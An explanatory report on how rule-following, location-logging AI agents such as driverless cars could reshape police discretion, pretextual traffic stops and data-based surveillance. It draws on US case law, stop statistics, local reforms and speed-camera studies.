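# How Rule-Following, Location-Logging AI Changes Police Discretion and State Surveillance

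## Why widespread minor lawbreaking gives the police power

Enforcement discretion is the freedom of officials to choose which violations to act on, against whom, and how severely. Officials have to choose because legislatures forbid more conduct than police and courts could ever punish. In the United States that choice is an important source of police power, especially on the road, where almost every driver breaks some rule and an officer who wants to stop a particular car can usually find a lawful reason. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as driving, buying, booking or filing, may change this. Engineers can design agents to follow the rules far more closely than people do, and agents often record where they have been and what they did there.

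### More law than anyone can enforce

The legal scholar William Stuntz (2001) argued in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* that the main effect of a criminal code is to empower prosecutors, who decide which of its many prohibitions to use. Anyone who reads the code as a list of what the state punishes, he wrote, "will be seriously misled". In a later passage on driving, quoted in First Things' book review *Nation of Laws?*, Stuntz wrote that "too much law amounts to no law at all". He argued that nearly all drivers violate traffic laws, so whether a given driver gets into trouble depends on the will of the enforcers.

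Surveys show that speeding is common. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers, and about half admitted to having driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the previous 30 days. About 62% of drivers thought the police would catch them for it. The share who sometimes go 5 mph over must be larger, because 15 over is a fairly serious violation and people tend to under-report their own lawbreaking. In focus groups for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), many drivers treated about 10 mph over the limit as acceptable and unlikely to bring a ticket. In the accompanying survey of more than 16,000 drivers, 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer than obeying the limit.

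These findings suggest that Stuntz's phrase goes a little too far. Drivers do follow an unwritten rule. Their speed depends strongly on what they think the police will tolerate, which is some way above the posted limit. Everyone driving between those two speeds is breaking the law, so an officer can choose which of them to stop, if any.

Speeding is the easiest violation to count, but drivers can commit many others. Pearl, in *The Fourth Amendment in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes another scholar's description of the rules a driver in Dallas faces, which include almost 800 pages on vehicles and traffic in the Texas code and more than 200 pages in the city's own. Not every page defines an offense, but together they define hundreds.

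American police acquired this power unintentionally. The legal historian Sarah Seo traces its growth in Cato Unbound's *From Courtesy, to Discretion… to Heightened Police Power* (2019). Before mass-produced cars arrived, around 1910, police forces were small and dealt mostly with people on the margins, such as vagrants and drunks. Then local governments wrote long traffic codes and found that everybody violated them, including the well-to-do. They hired more officers, whom police consultants advised to go easy on respectable drivers. An officer might ignore the infraction, give a warning, write a ticket or make an arrest. In 1932 a Los Angeles County grand jury asked the police to show courtesy to "the average citizen", but not to "dangerous and known criminals", which left officers to tell them apart at the roadside. Seo argues that the discretion police first used to spare respectable drivers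 later allowed them to single out racial minorities. This discretion also still benefits drivers who get off with a warning.

### From a violation to a search

Suppose a man in Illinois is driving 41 mph in a 35 mph zone, and the police officer behind him has only a hunch about the car. The hunch does not justify a stop, but the speeding does. Under the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Whren v. United States*, it does not matter that the officer has no interest in the speeding.

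A driver stopped for going six miles per hour over the limit has to hand over his documents, and the officer may order him out of the car and ask where he has been and whether he has been drinking. Illinois Legal Aid Online, a legal information service, tells drivers that they do not have to answer such questions and can refuse a request to search the car. A driver who does not know this, or who finds it hard to say no to an armed officer at night, may well agree to a search, and then the officer needs no further reason. If the driver refuses, the officer can still look through the window. If the officer sees a clear plastic bag of white powder on the passenger seat, he can search the car without anyone's consent.

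Such encounters are very common, though most end well before a search. The legal scholar Kamin cites a Stanford Open Policing Project estimate that police pull over more than 50,000 drivers on a typical day, or more than 20 million a year. According to Pearl, traffic stops are by far the most common contact that police initiate with the public.

Each step in the example has its own legal threshold. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a traffic stop counts as a seizure. If an officer has seen no violation, a brief stop requires reasonable suspicion, which means a "particularized and objective basis" for suspecting a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. R. W.* (2026) illustrates how much is enough. An officer in Washington answered a radio call about a suspicious vehicle at around two in the morning. Two people ran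 from a car as the police pulled in, and the driver began to back out with a rear door still open. The local appeals court disregarded the radio call and the running passengers, and found the remaining facts insufficient. The Supreme Court reversed because courts must consider all the circumstances together. The man driving 41 in a 35 zone has done nothing like this, but a minor violation is valuable to the police because it lets them stop a driver without such facts.

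Probable cause is a higher threshold: a "fair probability" that the police will find contraband or evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this standard in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A warrant is a magistrate's permission to search. The magistrate must be independent of the police, find probable cause, and specify what the police may search.

Police ordinarily need a warrant to search for evidence, but cars are an exception. In 1925 the Supreme Court upheld the warrantless search of a suspected bootlegger's car. FindLaw's *Vehicle Searches Under the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Court allows such searches because a car can drive away before a warrant arrives and because people expect less privacy in a car than at home. The officer still needs probable cause, but the officer decides at the roadside whether it exists, and a judge reviews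 that decision only afterwards, if at all.

The usual way to challenge a search or stop is to ask the court to suppress the evidence, which means excluding whatever the police obtained unlawfully. In the Washington case, the appeals court overturned the finding of guilt after ruling that the stop was unlawful. There are exceptions, the best known of which allows evidence when officers relied in good faith on a defective warrant. Suppression also does nothing for people whom the police stop, search and release, because they have lost time and dignity but there is no evidence to exclude.

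### Records in someone else's hands

The police can also learn where people have been by asking a company that has this information. Whether the Constitution limits this depends on whether the request counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which defines the term more narrowly than everyday usage does. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the two forms of search that courts recognize. The government may physically intrude on a protected place to get information, or it may violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The second form is the relevant one for stored data. If the police do neither, the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant, probable cause, or any suspicion.

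For a long time, the third-party doctrine governed company records. Under this rule, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company or another person. The Congressional Research Service's *Geofence and Keyword Searches* (2026) summarizes the two cases that established it. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. In 1979 it held the same for the numbers a person dials on a landline, since callers know they are giving those numbers to the telephone company. The Court reasoned in both cases that people who reveal their affairs to someone else take the risk that the other party will tell the government.

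In the 1970s, the third-party doctrine covered a few kinds of record. Applied strictly today, it would cover a large part of daily life, because using almost any digital service means giving data to the company that runs it. Congress has added some protection through the Stored Communications Act, which requires investigators to get anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data they want from a communications provider.

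The Court limited the third-party doctrine in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*. Police had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers to which a robbery suspect's phone had connected, in one batch covering 127 days. The Court held that this was a search and that the doctrine did not apply, because a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialed numbers, and because people do not really choose to share it. A phone generates the record just by operating, and it is hard to take part in modern life without a phone. The Court called its holding narrow and left the doctrine in place for bank records and the like. In June 2026, in *Chatrie*, it extended the same protection to as little as two hours of phone location data held by Google.

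### Two changes that may pull in opposite directions

In *How self-driving cars could determine the future of policing*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in 2017, the law professor Orin Kerr imagined a time, perhaps twenty years off, when most cars drive themselves and obey the traffic code perfectly. Police could follow such cars all day and never get a reason to pull one over. But the cars would also record their trips, down to the streets taken, as ride-hailing companies already did, and Kerr guessed that reconstructing past journeys would become routine police work. He acknowledged that all of this might turn out to be "hilariously wrong".

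Compliance removes the violation that justifies a stop, while logging creates a record that police can search without stopping anybody. The two could easily have opposite effects on police power. A stop takes up an officer's time, and the driver knows it is happening. A search of stored records takes little effort, can cover many people at once, and can reach back to a day when nobody suspected anything. Most of the people searched may never hear of it.

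People would not necessarily be worse off. An officer at the roadside decides alone and needs only a broken rule. If courts treat access to a car's trip log as a Fourth Amendment search, police will generally have to convince a magistrate that there is probable cause, which is much harder than catching someone driving 41 in a 35 zone. If courts instead treat the log as the company's own business record, police will face no constitutional requirement. Kerr noted in an essay for The Volokh Conspiracy, written while *Carpenter* was still pending, that the second answer was the traditional one. The Court has since protected phone location data twice, but a taxi company's log of its own vehicles is not obviously equivalent to a record of where a person's phone has been.

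Three outcomes seem possible. In the first, state power shrinks because police stop, question and search fewer people and don't demand more data to make up for it. Pearl expects fully autonomous cars to cut traffic violations drastically and to give police fewer chances to profile drivers by race. The benefit might be uneven at first. Elizabeth Joh, a scholar Pearl cites, worries that better-off people will get the cars first while everyone else can still be stopped. Local governments that depend on traffic fines would also have a motive to replace the lost revenue. Pearl reports a 2019 count by *Governing* magazine that found 583 cities and towns drawing at least a tenth of their general revenue from these fines, including 80 that drew more than half.

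Police power could also shift from roadside stops to searches of data. Kerr leaned toward this view, reasoning that when police lose power in one area, changes elsewhere often make up for it. A rise in data searches alone would not prove this, because police adopt useful technology whether or not they are losing power elsewhere. Better evidence would be police using records for the jobs that stops used to do, such as looking for drugs.

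A third possibility is that power may move to whoever writes the machine's rules. Today each driver decides whether to hold to 55 when the surrounding traffic is doing 65, and the police second-guess a few of them. With driverless cars, a company or a regulator makes that decision for a whole fleet. The same issue arises when an AI agent refuses an errand it judges illegal. The main questions are who sets the thresholds, whether the public can find out what they are, and whether officials can order a change. The three outcomes can occur together, and the mix may differ between groups of people.

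Most of the relevant evidence is American, which limits how well it applies to other countries. When cars obey traffic laws, the police lose power only where they need a reason to stop a car. Where they may stop any driver at will, they lose very little, while location logging still gives them some additional power. Driverless cars provide the most direct evidence because they are the most widely deployed AI agents that both follow public rules and log their location. They are unusual, however, because they work on public streets, where an officer can watch them and check their speed. Other agents do work that police could never observe from the roadside, such as filing taxes or booking clinic appointments.

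## The pretextual traffic stop: what the law allows and what the data show

In a pretextual stop, an officer stops a car for a minor violation in order to investigate something else. The Illinois officer who stops a car for speeding because of a hunch is making one. American courts allow these stops because of a drug case that began at a stop sign in Washington, D.C.

### Whren and the rulings around it

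On the evening of June 10, 1993, plainclothes vice officers in an unmarked car were patrolling what they considered a "high drug area" when they noticed a dark Pathfinder truck with temporary plates and two young Black men inside. *An Empirical Assessment of Pretextual Stops and Racial Profiling* (Rushin and Edwards, 2021) recounts that the truck stood at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds, and one occupant seemed to be looking at the other's lap. When the officers made a U-turn, the truck turned right without signaling and drove off at an "unreasonable" speed. The officers pulled it over, supposedly to warn the driver about his driving. One officer then saw two large plastic bags of crack cocaine in the hands of the passenger, Michael Whren.

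Whren and the driver, James Brown, asked the courts to suppress the drugs. They argued that the vice officers were looking for drugs and used the turn-signal violation only as a cover. The police department's rules supported their argument by barring plainclothes officers in unmarked cars from enforcing traffic laws unless someone was in immediate danger. Whren and Brown proposed that courts treat a stop as reasonable only if a reasonable officer would have made it to enforce traffic law.

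The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test in *Whren v. United States* (1996). The officers had probable cause to believe that Brown had broken traffic law, which made the stop reasonable whatever their motive. Justice Scalia wrote, "Subjective intentions play no role in ordinary, probable-cause Fourth Amendment analysis." He also declined to use police manuals as a standard because they vary from city to city, and constitutional rights would then vary too. A driver who thinks the police stopped him because of his race can bring an equal protection claim, but Rushin and Edwards point out that such claims are very hard to win.

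Whren and Brown also argued that there was too much traffic law, a problem Stuntz would write about a few years later. Scalia replied that he knew of no principle for deciding when a code is so broad, and violations so common, that a violation should no longer justify a stop. Any limit therefore has to come from a legislature, a police department, a prosecutor or a state constitution.

Other decisions give officers more power to make stops and to act during them. Under *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), an officer may order the driver out of the car without suspecting anything beyond the traffic violation. *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001) allows an officer to arrest a driver and take her to jail for an offense punishable only by a fine, in that case a Texas seat belt violation. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Court upheld a stop for one broken brake light, although the state required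 only one working light, because the officer's mistake about the law was reasonable.

*Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), by contrast, limits how long a stop can last. Once the officer has finished dealing with the ticket, he may not hold the driver even seven or eight minutes longer for a drug dog unless he has reasonable suspicion. He may still check the driver's license and look for outstanding warrants, which the Court regards as ordinary parts of a traffic stop.

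### Whom the police stop and search

Courts do not ask about motive, so the evidence on how officers use this power comes mostly from statistics. Researchers at the Stanford Open Policing Project, which has the largest collection, analyzed about 95 million stops that 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments made between 2011 and 2018. In the cities, police made about 0.20 stops a year per Black resident, 0.14 per white resident and 0.09 per Hispanic resident. These rates do not establish discrimination by themselves, because one group may drive more than another or break different rules, and there is no record of the drivers who broke a rule but were not stopped.

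The Stanford researchers addressed this with the veil-of-darkness test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006. It relies on officers having more trouble seeing a driver's race in the dark. At 7 p.m. it is dark in winter and light in summer, so researchers can compare stops at the same time of day, when much the same people should be on the road. If the share of Black drivers among those stopped is lower when it is dark, officers were probably taking race into account when they could see it. The researchers also made the comparison using only the weeks around the spring and fall clock changes, to keep seasonal changes in driving from affecting the results.

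In their model, darkness lowered the odds that a stopped driver was Black by about 4% for city police and 3% for state patrols. The effect is small, though the test probably misses some bias. Street lamps let officers see drivers at night, and the test cannot detect the effect of sending more patrols to Black neighborhoods. It can also overstate bias if daylight changes how one group drives more than another.

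A study for the Cato Institute (2023) used phone location data from drivers on a platform that requires location sharing, so it could measure how fast people were going whether or not the police stopped them. Minority drivers were 24–33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers going the same speed at the same place and time. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with the resident population. The location records also revealed how the police used their discretion, although most of the worry about such records concerns what they reveal about drivers.

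The second half of the Stanford analysis concerns searches. A common test for bias compares hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate for Black drivers may mean that officers search them on weaker evidence, but it can also occur when officers hold all drivers to the same standard. Suppose officers search anyone who seems at least 10% likely to have contraband. White drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and Black drivers have either a 5% or a 50% chance. Officers will search only the higher-risk drivers in each group, and will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers.

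The threshold test tries to recover the rule itself. It uses search rates and hit rates from many places to estimate both how risk varies within each group and how likely a driver must be to have contraband before officers search. According to *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026), it has become a leading method for detecting unequal treatment in policing data. The Stanford researchers had enough information to apply it to six city departments, with these results:

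| Drivers stopped by city police | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.9% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Black | 9.5% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Hispanic | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.6% |

On these estimates, city officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half the suspicion they required for white drivers. State patrols had higher thresholds and a smaller gap: 20.9% for white drivers, 16.0% for Black drivers and 13.9% for Hispanic drivers. These estimates depend partly on assumptions about how risk is distributed within each group, because the data alone do not determine the thresholds. The main results held when the researchers varied some of those assumptions considerably.

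The same researchers studied searches of drivers in Colorado and Washington, which removed one reason for a search when they legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. Searches then fell sharply in both states, and about a third fewer drivers went through a search that found nothing in the following year. There was no such drop in twelve states that had not legalized the drug. Yet officers in Colorado and Washington still searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers.

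### Does the rule on motive matter?

Washington State is a good place to study the effect of *Whren* because its courts changed the rule twice. In *State v. Ladson* (1999), the state supreme court held that Washington's constitution bars pretextual stops. In *State v. Arreola* (2012), it allowed "mixed-motive" stops, where the officer wants to investigate something else but also has a real traffic reason for the stop, which in practice brought the state close to *Whren* again.

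Rushin and Edwards examined 8,257,527 stops by the Washington State Patrol from 2008 through 2015. After *Arreola*, stops of nonwhite drivers increased relative to stops of white drivers, and the change was statistically significant. Most of the increase came in daylight, when troopers could see whom they were stopping. Rushin and Edwards concluded that permitting pretextual stops makes racial profiling more likely, and that *Whren* may have had this effect across the country.

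Asirvatham and Frakes (2022), in *Are Constitutional Rights Enough?*, studied the same rule change using more than 7 million stops and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the court's decision had little or no effect on the gap between nonwhite and white drivers. Washington legalized marijuana in the same year as *Arreola*, so they developed a method to separate the two effects.

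The second study addresses an obvious rival explanation, so the first is hard to treat as settled. It also offers a plausible explanation for the null result. An officer deciding whether to pull someone over has little reason to think about the remote chance that a court will suppress the evidence. A ban that rarely has consequences for officers may have changed little in 1999, in which case lifting it would also have changed little. Both results are limited evidence about city police, because state troopers mainly enforce traffic law on highways, and vice squads like the one that stopped Whren work quite differently.

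### Places that restricted low-level stops

Philadelphia went further than a rule about motive and took away some of the violations. Its Driving Equality law took effect in March 2022. Ross (2025), in *The Impacts of Philadelphia Traffic Enforcement Reform on Traffic Stops*, lists the eight violations it covers:

- a registration that expired less than 60 days ago
- a temporary registration displayed in the wrong place
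- a loosely fastened plate
- a single light out
- an obstructed side or rear window
- a bumper violation
- a missing inspection certificate
- a missing emissions inspection

All of these are still illegal, but an officer may stop a car for them only if he also sees a more serious violation. The police union sued, arguing that the city was overriding state law, but a judge dismissed the case (*Philly court tosses police union lawsuit over driving equality law*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

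The case for the law rested on the city public defenders' analysis of 309,530 stops from October 2018 to September 2019. According to Axios' *Philadelphia's ban of minor traffic stops takes effect* (2022), Black drivers made up 72% of the people stopped in a city whose population was 43% Black, and fewer than 1% of the stops turned up contraband or weapons.

Councilmember Isaiah Thomas, who sponsored the law, counted 54% fewer stops for the targeted violations in its first year, a drop of nearly 16,000. But racial disparities did not shrink, according to the headline of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia's driving equality law reduced traffic stops but not racial disparities* (2023). Two years later, Thomas still thought the law had fallen short of its goal, KYW Newsradio reported in *Philadelphia prohibited police stops for minor traffic offenses to fight racial disparity*.

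In a student thesis, Ross used city data from 2021 through 2024 to compare changes for Black and Latino drivers with changes for everyone else. The rates at which police frisked drivers, searched them and found contraband fell significantly more for Black and Latino drivers, but the number of stops did not. This is consistent with officers still stopping the same people for other violations but frisking or searching fewer of them. Ross could not check this because police had recorded no reason for the vast majority of stops before the law. The comparison group is also imperfect because the law protects white drivers with a broken tail light too.

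Other places kept the same violations as grounds for a stop but made pretextual stops less rewarding or more burdensome for police. In Ramsey County, Minnesota, which includes Saint Paul, the county attorney announced in 2021 that his office would stop prosecuting most felonies that resulted from such stops. *Traffic Safety Impacts of Reduced Police–motorist Interactions* (Chaudhary, Tison and Solomon, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by the Justice Innovation Lab, which found that pretextual stops in Saint Paul fell from 487 a month to 49.

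A Connecticut program identifies police departments with large racial disparities in their stops and works with them to reduce those disparities. *Driving Change* (Parker, Ross and Ross, 2024) found that the program reduced stops of minority drivers by about 24% and had no effect on stops of white drivers. A drop in pretextual stops, for things like broken lights, accounted for 85% of the reduction. Both results support the suspicion that officers respond more to supervisors and prosecutors than to the chance of losing evidence in court.

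California's approach is milder. Assembly Bill 2773 requires officers to tell people the reason for a stop before asking any questions about a crime or traffic violation. An officer can comply by truthfully mentioning a broken light, so the law does little against pretext directly. It does prevent an officer from first asking questions in the hope of finding a crime and then choosing the reason for the stop. Los Angeles police audit compliance every quarter, but the audits measure whether officers give a reason, not whether the requirement changes which stops they make.

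An older California law may have unintentionally had more effect. Since 2018, it has required officers to report demographic data on the people they stop. A San Diego police lieutenant told KPBS (2026) that the report can take 20 minutes and is one reason traffic stops have declined. San Francisco also restricts pretextual stops. Supporters quoted in Davis Vanguard's *San Francisco’s Traffic Stop Reform Leads to Decline in Racially Biased Stops* (2026) called the early results promising but preliminary.

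### Crashes

Opponents of these limits worry that drivers will become more reckless if police stop fewer of them. Chaudhary and colleagues studied crashes in six cities, three of which had large and lasting declines in stops. In Philadelphia, crashes causing death or serious injury rose, as did speed-related crashes, while total crashes fell slightly. Serious crashes also rose in Minneapolis, but not in Nashville, where the study period ended before the pandemic.

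Fatal and serious-injury crashes rose in two of the three cities where stops fell sharply, but they also rose in Chicago and Saint Paul, which the researchers had picked because their stops changed less. The study had no control cities, and two of the three large declines overlapped with the pandemic, so something other than enforcement may explain much of the increase. Ross, also without a control group, used Philadelphia data through 2023 and found fewer crashes per month after the law and no significant change in deaths.

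The Los Angeles Police Department's March 2022 restrictions on pretextual stops cannot explain most of the city's decline in stops or most of its rise in traffic deaths. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Traffic Enforcement Alternative* (2026) reports that all stops fell from 713,000 in 2019 to 331,000 in 2022, with most of the decline coming before the restrictions. The department attributes the decline to the pandemic and a shortage of officers as well as policy changes. Traffic deaths rose from 246 in 2019 to 336 in 2023, according to figures that Chaudhary and colleagues cite, and more than half of that rise had happened by the end of 2021.

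The best-controlled study comes from Fayetteville, North Carolina, where police redirected their stops toward dangerous driving from 2013 to 2016. Safety stops nearly quadrupled, to about 23,800 a year, and even stops for registration and equipment problems increased. Compared with a control group, crashes fell by 13%, injury crashes by 23% and deaths by 28%. Advocates of fewer stops often cite the study, as the Vera Institute of Justice does in *Police Are Stopping Fewer Drivers — and It’s Increasing Safety*, even though Fayetteville's police did not make fewer stops. The study is good evidence that stopping people for dangerous driving saves lives, but it provides little evidence about what happens when police simply stop fewer people.

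### Guns and wanted people

Police defend pretextual stops mainly as a way to find guns and people wanted for crimes. The Los Angeles Police Commission document, which the department wrote, relies on two experiments. In Kansas City in 1992, officers concentrated on an 80-block area with a homicide rate about 20 times the national average and seized more guns, some of which they spotted in plain view during traffic stops. In Indianapolis in 1997, police tried two approaches in areas with a lot of gun crime, one focused on particular offenders and places and the other more reliant on traffic stops. The department reports more gun seizures under both approaches and significantly less gun crime in areas with directed patrols.

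These experiments support intensive policing of a few very violent blocks. They provide weaker support for pretextual stops across a whole city. It is also hard to tell how much the stops contributed, because officers did several things at once.

Los Angeles has unusually useful figures because officers there must record which stops are pretextual. In the first eleven months of 2025, they made pretextual stops of 24,750 people, about 11% of everyone they stopped for traffic violations. They carried out 5,145 searches during these stops, finding some kind of evidence in 32.3% of them and a firearm in 5.0%, or 256. The department puts the national success rate for traffic-stop searches at about 15–22%, though it cautions against a direct comparison. For each search that found a gun, officers carried out about 20 searches and stopped about 97 people.

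In 2023 the same officers made fewer pretextual stops than in 2025 (19,701) but far more searches (9,077). Those searches found evidence 26.0% of the time and firearms 476 times. By 2025 officers searched more selectively, and a larger share of searches found evidence. The share that found guns barely changed, so the number of guns found fell roughly in line with the number of searches. Police are right that searching fewer people can mean finding fewer guns, although fewer people may also have been carrying them.

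Much of the public argument confuses two percentages. The Policing Project's *We Can't Only Enforce Our Way Out of a Deadly Traffic Crisis* cites several studies in which under 1% of traffic stops produced evidence of a serious crime. Police departments prefer to quote the success rate of searches, which is many times higher. Both can be correct, since officers search only a small share of the people they stop. Stops are the better denominator for judging the burden on the public, because everyone stopped bears some of it, while searches are better for judging an officer's suspicions.

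Neither percentage measures deterrence. If people leave their guns at home because they expect to be stopped, a low hit rate could be a sign of success. Testing this requires looking at what happens when police make far fewer stops. In Saint Paul, pretextual stops fell by 90%, and the evaluation that Chaudhary and colleagues summarize found no significant change in monthly gun seizures. Ross reports that the same evaluation found a short-term rise in crime that later reversed.

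The evidence from Philadelphia is less reassuring. An opinion piece in Broad + Liberty, which opposes the law, reports a 39% drop in contraband found and a 33% drop in searches leading to arrest. Ross found that overall recorded crime rose after the law while homicides fell, but had no control group to show whether the law affected either. Saint Paul's results seem to deserve more weight because stops there fell so steeply, but it is one mid-sized city.

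The claim about wanted people is harder to check because the Los Angeles figures cover drugs, weapons and other evidence but not arrests on outstanding warrants. The figures therefore understate what the stops produce by an unknown amount.

### What a pretext needs

A pretextual stop requires a violation, an officer who sees it, and a person to question. As long as people do the driving, the violation is the easiest of the three to find. Philadelphia removed eight violations as grounds for a stop, but an officer can usually follow a car until the driver commits a different one. Under *Heien*, a stop can be lawful even if there was no violation, provided the officer's mistake was reasonable.

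An officer has to be present and think the stop is worth the trouble, so staffing, paperwork and a prosecutor's announcement can matter more than a constitutional rule. If the car is empty, there is nobody to look nervous, give an inconsistent account of the evening or agree to a search. A speeding ticket sent by mail also gives the police no chance to observe the driver, ask questions or request a search.

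A driverless car that follows traffic rules would leave police with no violation to justify a stop, and sometimes with no one in the car to stop. In *Conventional Traffic Policing in the Age of Automated Driving*, Woods (2022), like Joh, worries about people who still drive themselves, and warns that police could direct more pretextual stops at them, with Black, Latino and poorer drivers most at risk.

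## Speed cameras and speed limiters: enforcement without an officer

A speed camera enforces the limit without an officer choosing whom to stop. European countries have used traffic cameras since the late 1970s, and New York installed the first American red-light cameras in 1993. Cameras give police no chance to search anyone, but people still decide where to put them and what speed triggers a ticket.

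### A proposal to automate the traffic stop

In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Joh proposed automating traffic enforcement to get rid of discretionary stops. She thought technology might work better than the courts, which would not examine officers' motives, or political pressure, which had produced a lot of data on racial profiling but few lasting changes in how police behaved.

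Federal planners at the time wanted new cars to exchange data with other cars and roadside equipment by short-range radio. The official aim was to prevent crashes, but a car that broadcast its speed, location and registration could also report its own violations. In one version Joh described, the first violation would set off a warning in the car and the second would lead to a ticket in the mail. She judged that machines could handle six of the seven reasons police most often gave for traffic stops, including speeding, vehicle defects and drunk driving. She was unsure only about seat belts, which the federal plans did not address.

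This would work only if the police also gave up most of these stops. Otherwise drivers would get automatic tickets on top of pretextual stops. If the police had given them up, Joh wrote, a ticket for the turn signal in Michael Whren's case would have gone out automatically, and the officers would have needed actual grounds to suspect a drug crime before stopping the car.

Joh considered the objection that nobody can remove discretion entirely. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found it even in parking enforcement, because a driver who gets back to the car in time can plead with the officer. Joh replied that an automated system gives the driver nobody to plead with. Discretion would return if the driver appealed, but appeals leave a paper record and roadside encounters usually don't.

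People may also depend on the law being only partly enforced. The criminologist Ronald Clarke suggested that they want "a sporting chance" of getting away with everyday offenses. Joh gave little weight to that wish, but she took more seriously the idea that traffic laws exist to prevent dangerous driving, which a person may judge better than a machine. Running a red light at a deserted rural intersection is less dangerous than running one outside a school. But an officer who can let the rural driver go can also single out drivers by race, and Joh saw no way to keep that discretion without risking discrimination.

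She was most cautious about the possibility that automated enforcement would alienate people. Research on procedural justice has found that people trust the police more after an encounter they consider fair, even if they get a ticket. Automated enforcement involves no such encounter, although biased stops alienate people too.

Joh's legal argument has held up less well. It relied partly on a 1983 Supreme Court decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. But a network in which every car constantly reports its location would produce a long record of people's movements, much like the phone records the Court later protected in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. The network was never built on that scale, and most automated traffic enforcement today uses fixed cameras.

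### How a camera ticket works

A sensor measures the speed of each passing car. If the speed is above a threshold, usually somewhat higher than the posted limit, a camera photographs the license plate. Red-light cameras work similarly. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports that they often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes.

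A person then usually checks the images. According to ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* (2022), an outside contractor in Chicago reviews the pictures and a video of the violation before a ticket goes to the car's owner. The owner gets the ticket because the camera identifies the car, not the driver, so a camera ticket is more like a parking ticket than an ordinary speeding ticket. In New York City it is a flat $50 fine with no license points, while a speeding ticket from a police officer can cost hundreds of dollars and add three points or more.

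When a camera records a speeding car, the police don't stop it, so they don't gain the powers to question and search that come with a stop. By the time the owner receives the ticket, any drugs that were in the car are probably gone. The driver also loses the chance that an officer might give only a warning.

The government still gets a photograph showing where a particular car was at a particular time. In a 2026 article for Vital City, three researchers who study New York's cameras recommended that the city delete this data frequently and keep it out of police databases. Without such rules, a camera that prevents a search at the roadside could still help the police investigate the driver later.

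### Effects on crashes

*Can speed cameras make streets safer?*, by the same researchers (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025), provides some of the best evidence on safety. It covers about 2,000 cameras that New York installed between 2014 and 2023. The city switched them on at different times, so the researchers could compare changes near newly active cameras with changes in places that did not yet have one. This helps separate the cameras' effect from citywide trends such as the pandemic.

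In the first seven months after a speed camera was installed in New York City, collisions within 900 feet of the intersection fell by about 30% and injuries by about 16%, according to Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025). Speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month, which suggests that drivers learned where the cameras were and slowed down. The study used only crashes reported to the police, so it missed some. New York's cameras are all in school zones, so the effect could be different on a highway.

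The 30% figure may be high. Another study of New York, summarized in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025), found a 14% reduction in crashes. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that the study also found a slower response, with drivers taking about six months to change their behavior, and that the effects varied by neighborhood.

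NYC DOT (2025), the city's transportation department, reported a much larger number, a 94% reduction in speeding at camera locations. Drivers clearly slow down for cameras, but the figure doesn't measure how fast they go elsewhere. The department also found 14% fewer injuries and deaths at the sites where cameras went up in 2022.

The Fayetteville study found that stopping people for dangerous driving made roads safer. Even if the lower estimates are right, the New York studies suggest that a city can get at least some of that benefit without stopping anyone.

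### Who gets the tickets in Chicago

To learn whether cameras treat drivers more evenly than police do, researchers need to know who is on the road. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, estimated the racial makeup of road users on streets across Chicago using phone location data from 46 million trips. They compared the results with about 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets from 2019.

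*Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024), a summary by one of the study's researchers, reports that on roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of camera tickets and about 70% of police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers received about half of the camera tickets and less than 20% of the stops.

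The two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable. Police record the race of the drivers they stop, but camera tickets don't include it. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that the researchers inferred race from the census tract to which the city mailed the ticket. The traffic data also came from 2020, a year after the tickets and stops. These problems could easily account for the difference between 50% and 54%, but they are less likely to account for the much larger gap between the cameras and the police.

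ProPublica had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion two years earlier, after analyzing 3.1 million speed and red-light camera tickets that went to Chicago residents from 2015 through 2019. About 38% went to majority-Black ZIP codes, which had 27% of the city's households. Households there received about four tickets each over the five years, more than twice the rate in majority-white areas.

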